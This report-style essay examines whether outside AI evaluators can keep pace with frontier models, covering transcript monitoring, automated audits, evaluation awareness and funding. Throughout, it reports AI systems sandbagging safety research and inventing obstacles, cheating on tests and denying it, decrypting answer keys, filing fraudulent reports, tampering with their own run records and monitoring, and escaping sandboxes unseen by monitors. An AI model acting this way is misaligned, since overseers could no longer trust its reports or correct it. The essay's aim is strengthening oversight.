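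The rule also assumes that a reader recognises a failure on sight. A reader who notices only half of them needs twice as many samples, and some failures don't show in a single transcript. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless steps to safety research tasks, dropping solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. When they gave it otherwise matched coding tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria if the task looked like safety research and about 16% if it looked like capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misaligned, according to the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Any one of those transcripts shows a model doing a hard task badly, which is common. Only the comparison revealed the pattern, so a larger random sample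 would have helped only if somebody had thought to sort it by topic.

Finally, the model must behave the same whether or not anyone is checking, and Transluce's results already cast doubt on that. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample real use. He told Krywko that test environments cannot be trusted alone and that auditors must find a way "to sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt was not convinced by having people evaluate random interactions, saying "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

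Chiodo and Steinhardt worry about different errors. Chiodo fears that a test will misrepresent how the model behaves now, and a random sample of real use is a good remedy for that. Steinhardt fears problems that have not happened yet, which no sample of past behaviour contains. His objection matters most for failures so severe that the first one is a disaster. For ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice given once in a thousand conversations, finding the problem after a few thousand cases is far better than never finding it. Some of the disagreement would disappear if auditors could sample internal deployment, a company's use of its own unreleased models, because they would see problems in real use before the public encountered them.

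### Letting AI read the transcripts

Chiodo and Steinhardt were discussing people who read transcripts, and people are slow. AI models can do most of the reading. A small team would typically proceed like this:

1. It collects transcripts, or the reasoning that agents wrote out as they worked.
2. A cheap filter picks out the ones that look suspicious.
3. A more capable model reads those, decides whether something went wrong, quotes the evidence and rates how serious it is.
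4. Software groups similar cases, so that a thousand complaints turn into a few dozen patterns.
5. People read examples from each pattern, along with some transcripts that the filter passed, to learn how often the models are wrong.

OpenAI tried most of this on ChatGPT, as Sheahan (2026) described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. Its filter looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. Reasoning models then judged what ChatGPT had done. In one case, it had written a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows of a user's data when the request was ambiguous. In another, it had promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and kept the user waiting for hours.

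Because nobody had told the judges what kinds of failure to look for, they can find kinds of problem that no tester has thought of, which partly answers Steinhardt. But they can find them only after some users have run into them, and only in conversations that pass the filter. A user who is pleased with a harmful answer won't become upset, so the filter misses that conversation, and OpenAI searched only conversations whose users' settings allowed it.

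Sheahan also compared the judges with human experts, on a test set that contained more problem cases than real traffic does. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating how serious they were. The gap was large enough that Sheahan concluded o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for the job. This is one of the better reasons to think monitoring capacity can grow without hiring, because the checkers' tools improve along with the models they check.

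How much work remains for people depends on the number of false alarms. The three million samples in the bottom row of the table should contain about three real failures. If an AI monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, it will raise about 30,000 false alarms, which would take 2,500 hours to read at five minutes each. If a second, more careful model clears 99% of those false alarms and keeps 90% of the real failures, about 300 false alarms remain, or 25 hours of reading. The chance of catching at least one real failure falls from 95% to about 91%. These error rates are invented, but they show how AI could shrink a year's work for 140 people to less than a week for one person. The method breaks if both models overlook the same things, because the second then removes false alarms but does nothing about the failures that the first one missed.

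Reading everything takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI said monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, according to a Ukrainian report, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026). The amount needed grows in proportion to the work, as in the proportion premise, but the scarce resource is now computing power. A nonprofit can't spend a fifth of what a developer spends on running its agents, but it can afford to read a sample.

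Evaluators can also find failures faster by choosing which conversations to check. LASER, a method described on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick the conversations most worth checking. A sample chosen this way isn't random, so evaluators need a separate random one to learn how common the failures are.

Another shortcut, importance sampling, does preserve the rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers much more often, and then corrects for the change. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the original would give it once in a million, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an answer. A few hundred tries can then replace millions. The method estimates how likely a harmful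 answer is to a given question, but it doesn't predict which questions people will ask. Outsiders also can't normally make an unsafe copy of a closed model, so without the developer's help they can use the method only on open-weight models.

### Sending one model to test another

Reading transcripts shows what has already happened. An automated audit tries to provoke failures, which is closer to what Steinhardt wants. An evaluator describes a behaviour in plain words, such as lying about finished work. An AI auditor works out what that behaviour might look like and invents dozens or hundreds of situations that could bring it out. It then plays the user in each one, adjusting to the model's replies, and another AI model scores the transcripts. From one paragraph of description, the evaluator can get several hundred scored conversations. Writing and running those tests by hand could take weeks.

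The auditor deliberately looks for failures, so the share it finds doesn't measure how often they happen in real use. OpenAI made this point in December 2026, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), and added that the results depend on the auditor's methods, access and resources. OpenAI combines these audits with fixed tests, to compare one model with the next, and with monitoring of real use.

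### Where the tools fail and people have to step in

METR has shown that a small nonprofit can learn a lot by using AI to read models' reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. In a separate experiment, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that the model had used it.

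That is encouraging for dangerous plans that take a lot of thought, but it depends on seeing the reasoning. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it couldn't run evaluations that need a model's private reasoning, which is partly why it settled for broad impressions instead of precise comparisons. Reading the reasoning isn't always enough either. In most sessions where GPT-6 Astra underperformed, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so.

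AI reviewers' results from 2026 are worse where the agents were more capable and had something to hide. Gioino reported that Chan described the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack as "super, super unreliable". In the hospital data case, the AI model grading the agent's work marked some of the offending answers wrong and others right, according to Forlini. In October, another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. A team that uses AI to review records therefore also has to check the AI's reviews.

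AI agents make enough errors to need supervision, even on routine tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of cases when researchers asked them to monitor a training run. Such monitoring mostly means noticing that a run has stalled or gone wrong, which is easier than noticing that a model is deceiving someone.

People still have to decide what counts as a failure. Sheahan's judges were only as good as their agreement with human experts, so people had to label the cases first. Some of the judges' findings fell outside OpenAI's written rules or on their borderline. Similarly, METR found that an AI agent's solutions to a small set of real software tasks often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

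A model's motives are even harder to check. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. Automatic scores can't show which explanation is right, though what OpenAI should do depends heavily on the answer.

An outside team with little money will get the most from its people by having them test the monitors that read AI agents' transcripts, as METR has done at Anthropic and OpenAI. The team can run agents that misbehave on purpose and count how many the monitor catches. This takes about the same effort whether the monitor reads a thousand transcripts a day or a billion, so the work doesn't have to grow with the industry. The team does have to repeat the test whenever a new model might have learned to get past the monitor.

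## Whether checks can keep pace with new models

Even a small industry could release models faster than outsiders can check them. A company with fifty employees that released a strong new model every week would give outside testers far less time than a company with ten thousand that released one every two years. Testers have to finish a check before its result goes out of date, and adding more of them doesn't always help, because some steps take as long for fifty people as for five.

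### From access to report

A test before release usually runs like this:

1. The developer gives the testers access to the model, in most cases through an API, with a guide to setting it up.
2. The testers connect the model to their own software, which supplies tasks and tools, and make trial runs to check that nothing in the set-up holds the model back.
3. They run the whole set of tasks, several times each because results vary.
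4. They read the transcripts to find out whether the successes were genuine.
5. They write a report, and the developer checks the text for confidential material.

Testers can lose time because the model they receive may be unfinished. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of a Claude model alongside three finished models. If a developer keeps training a model after handing over a snapshot, the testers must repeat part of their work or report on a version that won't be released.

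The third step suffers most from the windows of a few days and the shared, capped connections that testers described to Axios in July 2026. Suppose a team wants to run the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, and makes six attempts at each task, for a total of 1,368 runs of three hours each. If the connection allows 30 runs at once and three teams share it equally, each team gets ten, and its tests take 17 days. A team with the connection to itself would need less than six days. All these figures except the number of tasks are invented, but they show why hiring more testers doesn't help here, since the testers are waiting for the model.

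Testers can't safely skip reading the transcripts to save time, because undetected cheating would inflate a model's score, as it could have for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI models can do much of this reading, but the developer may restrict which ones testers use. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI, the British state institute, to use only OpenAI's models to process raw reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

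### Seven weeks between releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. A five-day test of Opus 5.5 would have taken about a tenth of the 48 days between those releases, and even the 17-day test in the example would have fit. That test would be much harder to fit in for a team that follows the whole frontier, because the forecast of about 15 new models a year means one every three and a half weeks.

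Outside testers could have more time with new models than release dates suggest. Tech Trenches recounts that Anthropic held back its first Mythos model from February to June. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Outsiders therefore risk learning late what AI can do. A company that keeps a model for four months before selling it could give testers access for much of that time, so if they get only a few days, that is largely the company's choice.

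The models also improve quickly from one release to the next. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI found the length of hacking tasks AI can complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 estimated the doubling time at under five months. At one doubling every five months, tasks get about a quarter longer in 48 days and more than five times longer in a year. A report on September's model is therefore still a fair guide to what November's can do, but a test built to challenge this year's models will probably be too easy for next year's.

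### Why tests wear out

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from history to genetics, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Leading models have since stayed between 88% and 93%, and they can hardly go higher without cheating because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). MMLU's intended successor, Humanity's Last Exam, appeared in early 2025, when the best score was 13.4%. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 working with tools.

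Hacking tests have the same problem. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, described "a crisis in benchmarking" to Axios. If every model scores 95%, he said, companies may be training on the test. Cisco built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its security models.

Test answers also leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Some of the answers had appeared in papers, blog posts and software forums, where a model could come across them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Models cheat on tests that haven't leaked, too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five frontier models hacking tasks, that all five cheated,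 and that most would not admit it when asked.

Hard tests matter most when testers want to show that a model is not dangerous. If a model fails every task in a well-run hacking test, that is some evidence that it can't carry out similar attacks. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, the test can no longer support that conclusion, and testers need harder tasks to find the model's limits.

### The measure that ran short of hard tasks

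METR designed its time horizon to last longer than an ordinary benchmark. It paid programmers to do the tasks and recorded how long they took, from a few seconds to many hours. For each model, it then fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* grows, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is one half. METR (2026) stressed that the time horizon represents the human labour a model can replace, and that models usually finish much faster than people. A model with a 12-hour time horizon therefore does not necessarily work for 12 hours on its own.

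In early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The hardest tasks in the suite took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of them. With *k* set to 1, the formula gives a model a 14% chance on a 30-hour task if its time horizon is 5 hours, 29% if it is 12, and 69% if it is 66. Given only five such tasks, a model would solve about one with a time horizon of 5 or 12 hours, and three or four with a time horizon of 66. A few lucky runs can therefore change the estimate a lot. Shorter tasks do less to narrow the estimate as the model comes to solve nearly all of them.

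METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20. METR had already increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 that January. This lowered the upper bound of the interval for the previous model, Opus 4.5, from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the suite was short of hard tasks again for the next model. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and few experienced programmers will leave their jobs for a month to be timed on one.

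By June 2026, cheating and a shortage of hard tasks kept METR from giving a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR still assesses what new models can do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in November, has a section on a METR report about the model's capabilities. The time horizon can still set a floor, since an interval of 5 to 66 hours rules out a model that manages only one-hour tasks, but it no longer sets the useful ceiling people need to judge whether a model is safe to release.

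Lee raises a deeper problem that harder tasks won't solve, which is that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to grade, while much real work depends on other people and changing goals. This matters more for longer tasks, because even human managers often disagree about whether a month's work was done well.

### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes tests less useful over time even when nobody has leaked them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to estimate how likely each was to be a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading closed models also did far better than chance.

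Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported in December that, according to OpenAI, each generation of its models is better at detecting when it is being tested. Models notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. A new model may therefore recognize a test that its predecessor did not, and even a simulation built from real conversations can be detected.

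Recognising a test would do little harm if models behaved the same way regardless. Transluce's study of August 2026 changed only what models were told about the user, so any consistent difference in behaviour must have come from that description. The average effect was small, which is reassuring about that one clue. The study is weaker evidence about scenarios that look fake as a whole, and the effect could still be large on a few tasks.

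*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher who writes as peralice, reports a much larger effect in a single test designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the behaviour of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative. If they hold, testing Fable 5.1 would not have warned testers that a single sentence could matter so much in the next model.

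Models that suspect they are being tested can still look worse than they do in real use. In November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's coding agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned that they might be under evaluation in 57% to 84% of test runs, against 5% to 23% of real cases. Models that correctly guessed what the test was measuring succeeded 61% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 23% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Infobae notes that the test and real cases matched only approximately.

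In an experiment described by Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when they inserted them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work showing that both the size and the direction of such effects vary between models, so testers can't correct for awareness of being tested by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

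Developers can look for signs that a model knows it is being tested in its internal states as well as in its words. Anthropic applied tools that read a model's internal states to its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, it found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the choices changed. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

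One evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could better recognition of tests, and the test results look the same either way.

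Testers can make tests more realistic or suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also suggests keeping information about evaluations out of the training data, which only the developer can do.

### Watching models instead of testing them

If tests become unreliable, monitors can watch what models do in use. AISI defines a system's monitorability as how well monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) found that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

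Some checks rely on models having to write out difficult reasoning, where a monitor can read it. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

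AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The version AISI tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, which suggests that a stronger sandbox also makes monitoring more effective.

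The documents on GPT-6 Astra, as summarized by 凤凰网, give mixed evidence. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become much harder to monitor. Its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning revealed these attempts. METR found no evidence that the model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. In a separate test reported by Exame, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference, but plausible excuses in the reasoning may have misled the reviewer.

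AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. It saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. Outsiders who rely on transcripts have to keep checking how much they can still learn from each model's transcripts.

### Testing earlier, and on a schedule

If testers have too few days before a release, they could stop organising their work around releases. Hobbhahn wants outside testing during training because he thinks release is no longer the important barrier: "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." The attack on Hugging Face happened during a safety test, which supports his view, as does AISI's point that companies use models internally for months before release.

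Reviews at fixed intervals would also keep the workload from growing with the pace of releases. A developer that releases a model every 48 days brings out seven or eight a year, but quarterly reviews would still take only four rounds of work. METR's periodic assessments of whole companies take this approach. So does the auditing schedule that Brundage and colleagues propose, which adds extra reviews for major models released between rounds.

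Access during training would also help with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests. Testers could compare snapshots of one model to see whether its good behaviour and its evaluation awareness grew at the same time. If the behaviour improved first, better training would be a more likely explanation than test recognition.

Results from testing a model during training can go out of date, because the model may change again before release. Testing unfinished models for dangerous abilities also requires strong containment. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard for people to build a sandbox that can contain something much smarter than they are. Outsiders can do this testing only if the developer gives them access long before it has a product to sell.

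### Slowing the developers

The other reply is to give everyone more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators at AI companies, having democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI, and coordinating with China while the United States kept its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these proposals into principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models.

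The new element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei suggests a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. AISI's letter to the prime minister helps explain his concern. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February, Inc. Russia reported. AISI's leaders cautioned that shortages of computing power and data could still slow progress, and that many of the figures come from the developers.

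Anthropic decided on its own to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the time would go mainly into protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

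The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
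| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that effect. The figures rest on uncertain assumptions. The group itself wants to go much further, by pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown, because it expects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build superintelligent AI first.

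Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back, while the 2 to 3 days measure how much later dangerous AI arrives. Both can be true, because a voluntary delay can badly hurt a company's position and still make little difference to everyone else.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because the company set the original date, announced the change and decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Since a false statement there carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way. The 14-day rule is even harder to check because it exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which work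 qualifies.

A waiting period can also help outside testers, a benefit the estimates leave out, because it sets a fixed time when the developer has the finished model but can't yet build on it. Fourteen days is longer than the windows some testers described to Axios, and 60 days is more than three times the length of the 17-day test in the example. Neither helps unless the testers get the model on the first day. A delay to pretraining gives them no extra time with any existing model, though they could use six weeks to replace tests that are no longer useful.

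## Money, staff and computing power of the nonprofits

Replacing worn-out tests takes money, people and computing power as well as time. The critics' second premise is that outsiders' capacity to check the industry grows more slowly than the industry itself. METR is a good test of this because its finances are easy to follow and it had a very good year in 2026. If even METR is falling behind, poorer groups probably are too.

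### METR beside Anthropic

METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all of it donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which lists figures from the group's tax filing. That October it announced its first institutional-scale funding, from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, more than five times its contributions in all of 2024.

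Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. METR's $71 million is about 0.4% of that, or about nine hours of revenue. That percentage overstates METR's relative income, because it compares six months of fundraising with three months of sales, and donors may pay out their commitments over several years. Anthropic's revenue from April to September was $28.5 billion, and METR's $71 million is 0.25% of that.

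The other Anthropic figures in the table come from the company's filings for its stock market listing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. The amount for computing is Tom's Hardware's estimate.

| | METR | Anthropic |
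|---|---|---|
| Money coming in | $13.6 million in 2024; about $71 million committed in six months of 2026 | $28.5 billion in revenue, April to September 2026 |
| Spending | $8.2 million in 2024, on everything | At least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, on computing for training, research and internal use alone |
| Reserves | $5.4 million in net assets, end of 2024 | About $132 billion in cash and investments, end of June 2026 |
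| Staff | Fewer than 50, October 2026 | About 5,300, end of September 2026 |

Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its reserves in the first half of 2026, about 14 times what donors had promised METR. METR checks OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic.

The critics' premise is about growth, though, and the gap in growth is narrower. In the year to September 2026, Anthropic's trailing twelve-month revenue grew about thirteenfold, but its headcount grew by about 170%, from roughly 2,000 people to 5,300. Revenue is a poor measure of how much needs checking, because METR has no extra model to test when a customer doubles its use of the same one. Headcount is a somewhat better measure, although it leaves out the growing amount of work that agents do.

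METR had about 35 employees when Business Insider interviewed its chief executive, Beth Barnes, some time before the August announcement, according to Business Standard. It had fewer than 50 in October, so its staff grew by at most 40% in between. METR may be hiring about as fast as Anthropic if that growth took a few months, but it is falling well behind if it took a year. Either way, its money has grown much faster than its staff.

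### Where the other groups get their money

Like METR, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks, raised a lot in 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists its larger donations, shows $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, compared with a grant of $8.5 million in April 2025. For contrast, the table also includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI and doesn't test companies' models. Its figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and those for the benchmark company Vals AI come from CNBC.

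| Organisation | Form | Latest figure | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | About $71 million committed in six months of 2026 | Foundations and individual donors |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | $26.1 million in grants in 2026 | Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Nonprofit | $1.5 million received and $6.5 million spent in 2024 | That year, mostly its own reserves |
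| Vals AI | For-profit company | $40 million funding round in August 2026 | Investors |

Recent figures for Transluce, AVERI, Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project and AI Now Institute are harder to find, so it is unclear how widely the new money has spread. Nonprofit income is also uneven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reserves could cover a shortfall like the one in 2024 for about three years. All of Epoch AI's $26.1 million comes from one grant-maker, which could change its priorities.

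Evaluators can raise money by selling shares, as Vals AI and Apollo Research have done. But investors expect a return, and an evaluator's obvious customers are AI companies and the businesses that use their models.

METR, by contrast, has tightened its rules on donations. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, apparently from 2025, Barnes said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The rule is expensive because a stock market listing will make many Anthropic employees rich, and some of them worry about AI enough to want to pay for outside checks. Softer ties to the companies may still bias an evaluator's findings.

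METR takes some public money. It lists AISI among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on judging the risk that people lose control of AI.

### What the money buys

Salaries made up half of METR's spending in 2024, and pay has since risen sharply. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement for a research job in March, offered $285,548 to $503,116. Everyone whose pay appears in the 2024 tax filing earned less than the bottom of that range, even counting pay from related organisations, though some may have worked for only part of the year. Another advertisement, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, with possibly much more for very experienced researchers.

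If METR has 50 employees with an average salary of $300,000, which allows for lower-paid operations staff, salaries cost $15 million a year. If salaries are still half of all spending, METR needs $30 million a year, and the $71 million in new commitments will last a little over two years. METR can afford its present size, but to grow much larger it has to keep raising money at something like the 2026 rate.

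A single check can still be cheap. One METR employee tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents over three weeks. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's, also over three weeks. Even at the top of the advertised range, three weeks of one researcher's time costs about $29,000 in salary. Two METR employees and a contractor produced the report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for it.

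For larger projects, nonprofits have to build some tests themselves. For its 2026 report on risks at four developers, METR used four of its own benchmarks and two from elsewhere. It also gave agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, and at least one government unit can save money by using it instead of building its own.

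Tests of hacking ability are among the most expensive to make. Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted a price of $50,000 to $100,000 for one unpublished software flaw. At that price, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, up to a quarter of what METR spent in 2024. Canal told Axios that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A flaw also stops being useful once the software's maker fixes it or a model has learned of it.

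When Canal raised the problem with a frontier developer, the company replied that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would be much cheaper, but it would mean deliberately pointing a capable hacking model at other people's systems, as Irregular's tests had done by accident.

### The cost of keeping secrets

Evaluators with good access have to protect the confidential material they receive. METR holds credentials for unreleased models, model reasoning that developers don't publish, and in some cases information about training methods and release dates. METR (2026) described two security incidents that illustrate the burden of protecting this material.

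In March 2026 a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud computer that could be reached from the internet through a Google login. A fault in the web application, which the researcher had used AI to write, silently switched the login off. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 worth of model use, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

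METR didn't notice at first because its own large evaluations also use enormous amounts of text and produce strange errors, and its staff had become used to both. There was no bill to alert anyone, and the key had no spending limit. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the key worked only with public models.

In May, attackers who seemed to be after money, and possibly access to frontier models, used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They also tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. In the same weeks, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished data, including some output from sensitive models that METR had mistakenly put in the database. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. METR and its security consultants found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug, and believe that nobody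 took sensitive information in either incident.

METR has since hired a security lead, made plans to hire a full-time engineer, bought more help from its consultants and separated its public systems from its internal ones. These measures do not add any checks of AI companies. A group of ten people with the same access would need much of the same protection, so security takes up the largest share of resources at the smallest evaluators, and a developer worried about leaks has a legitimate reason to refuse them access.

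### Free model use, and who goes without

METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free model use for its evaluations, research and engineering. The theft gives an idea of what this is worth. The thief used up $600,000 in three weeks. At that rate, a year's use would cost more than $10 million, which is more than METR's total spending in 2024. Epoch AI received a grant of the same amount, $600,000, as a computing budget in July 2026.

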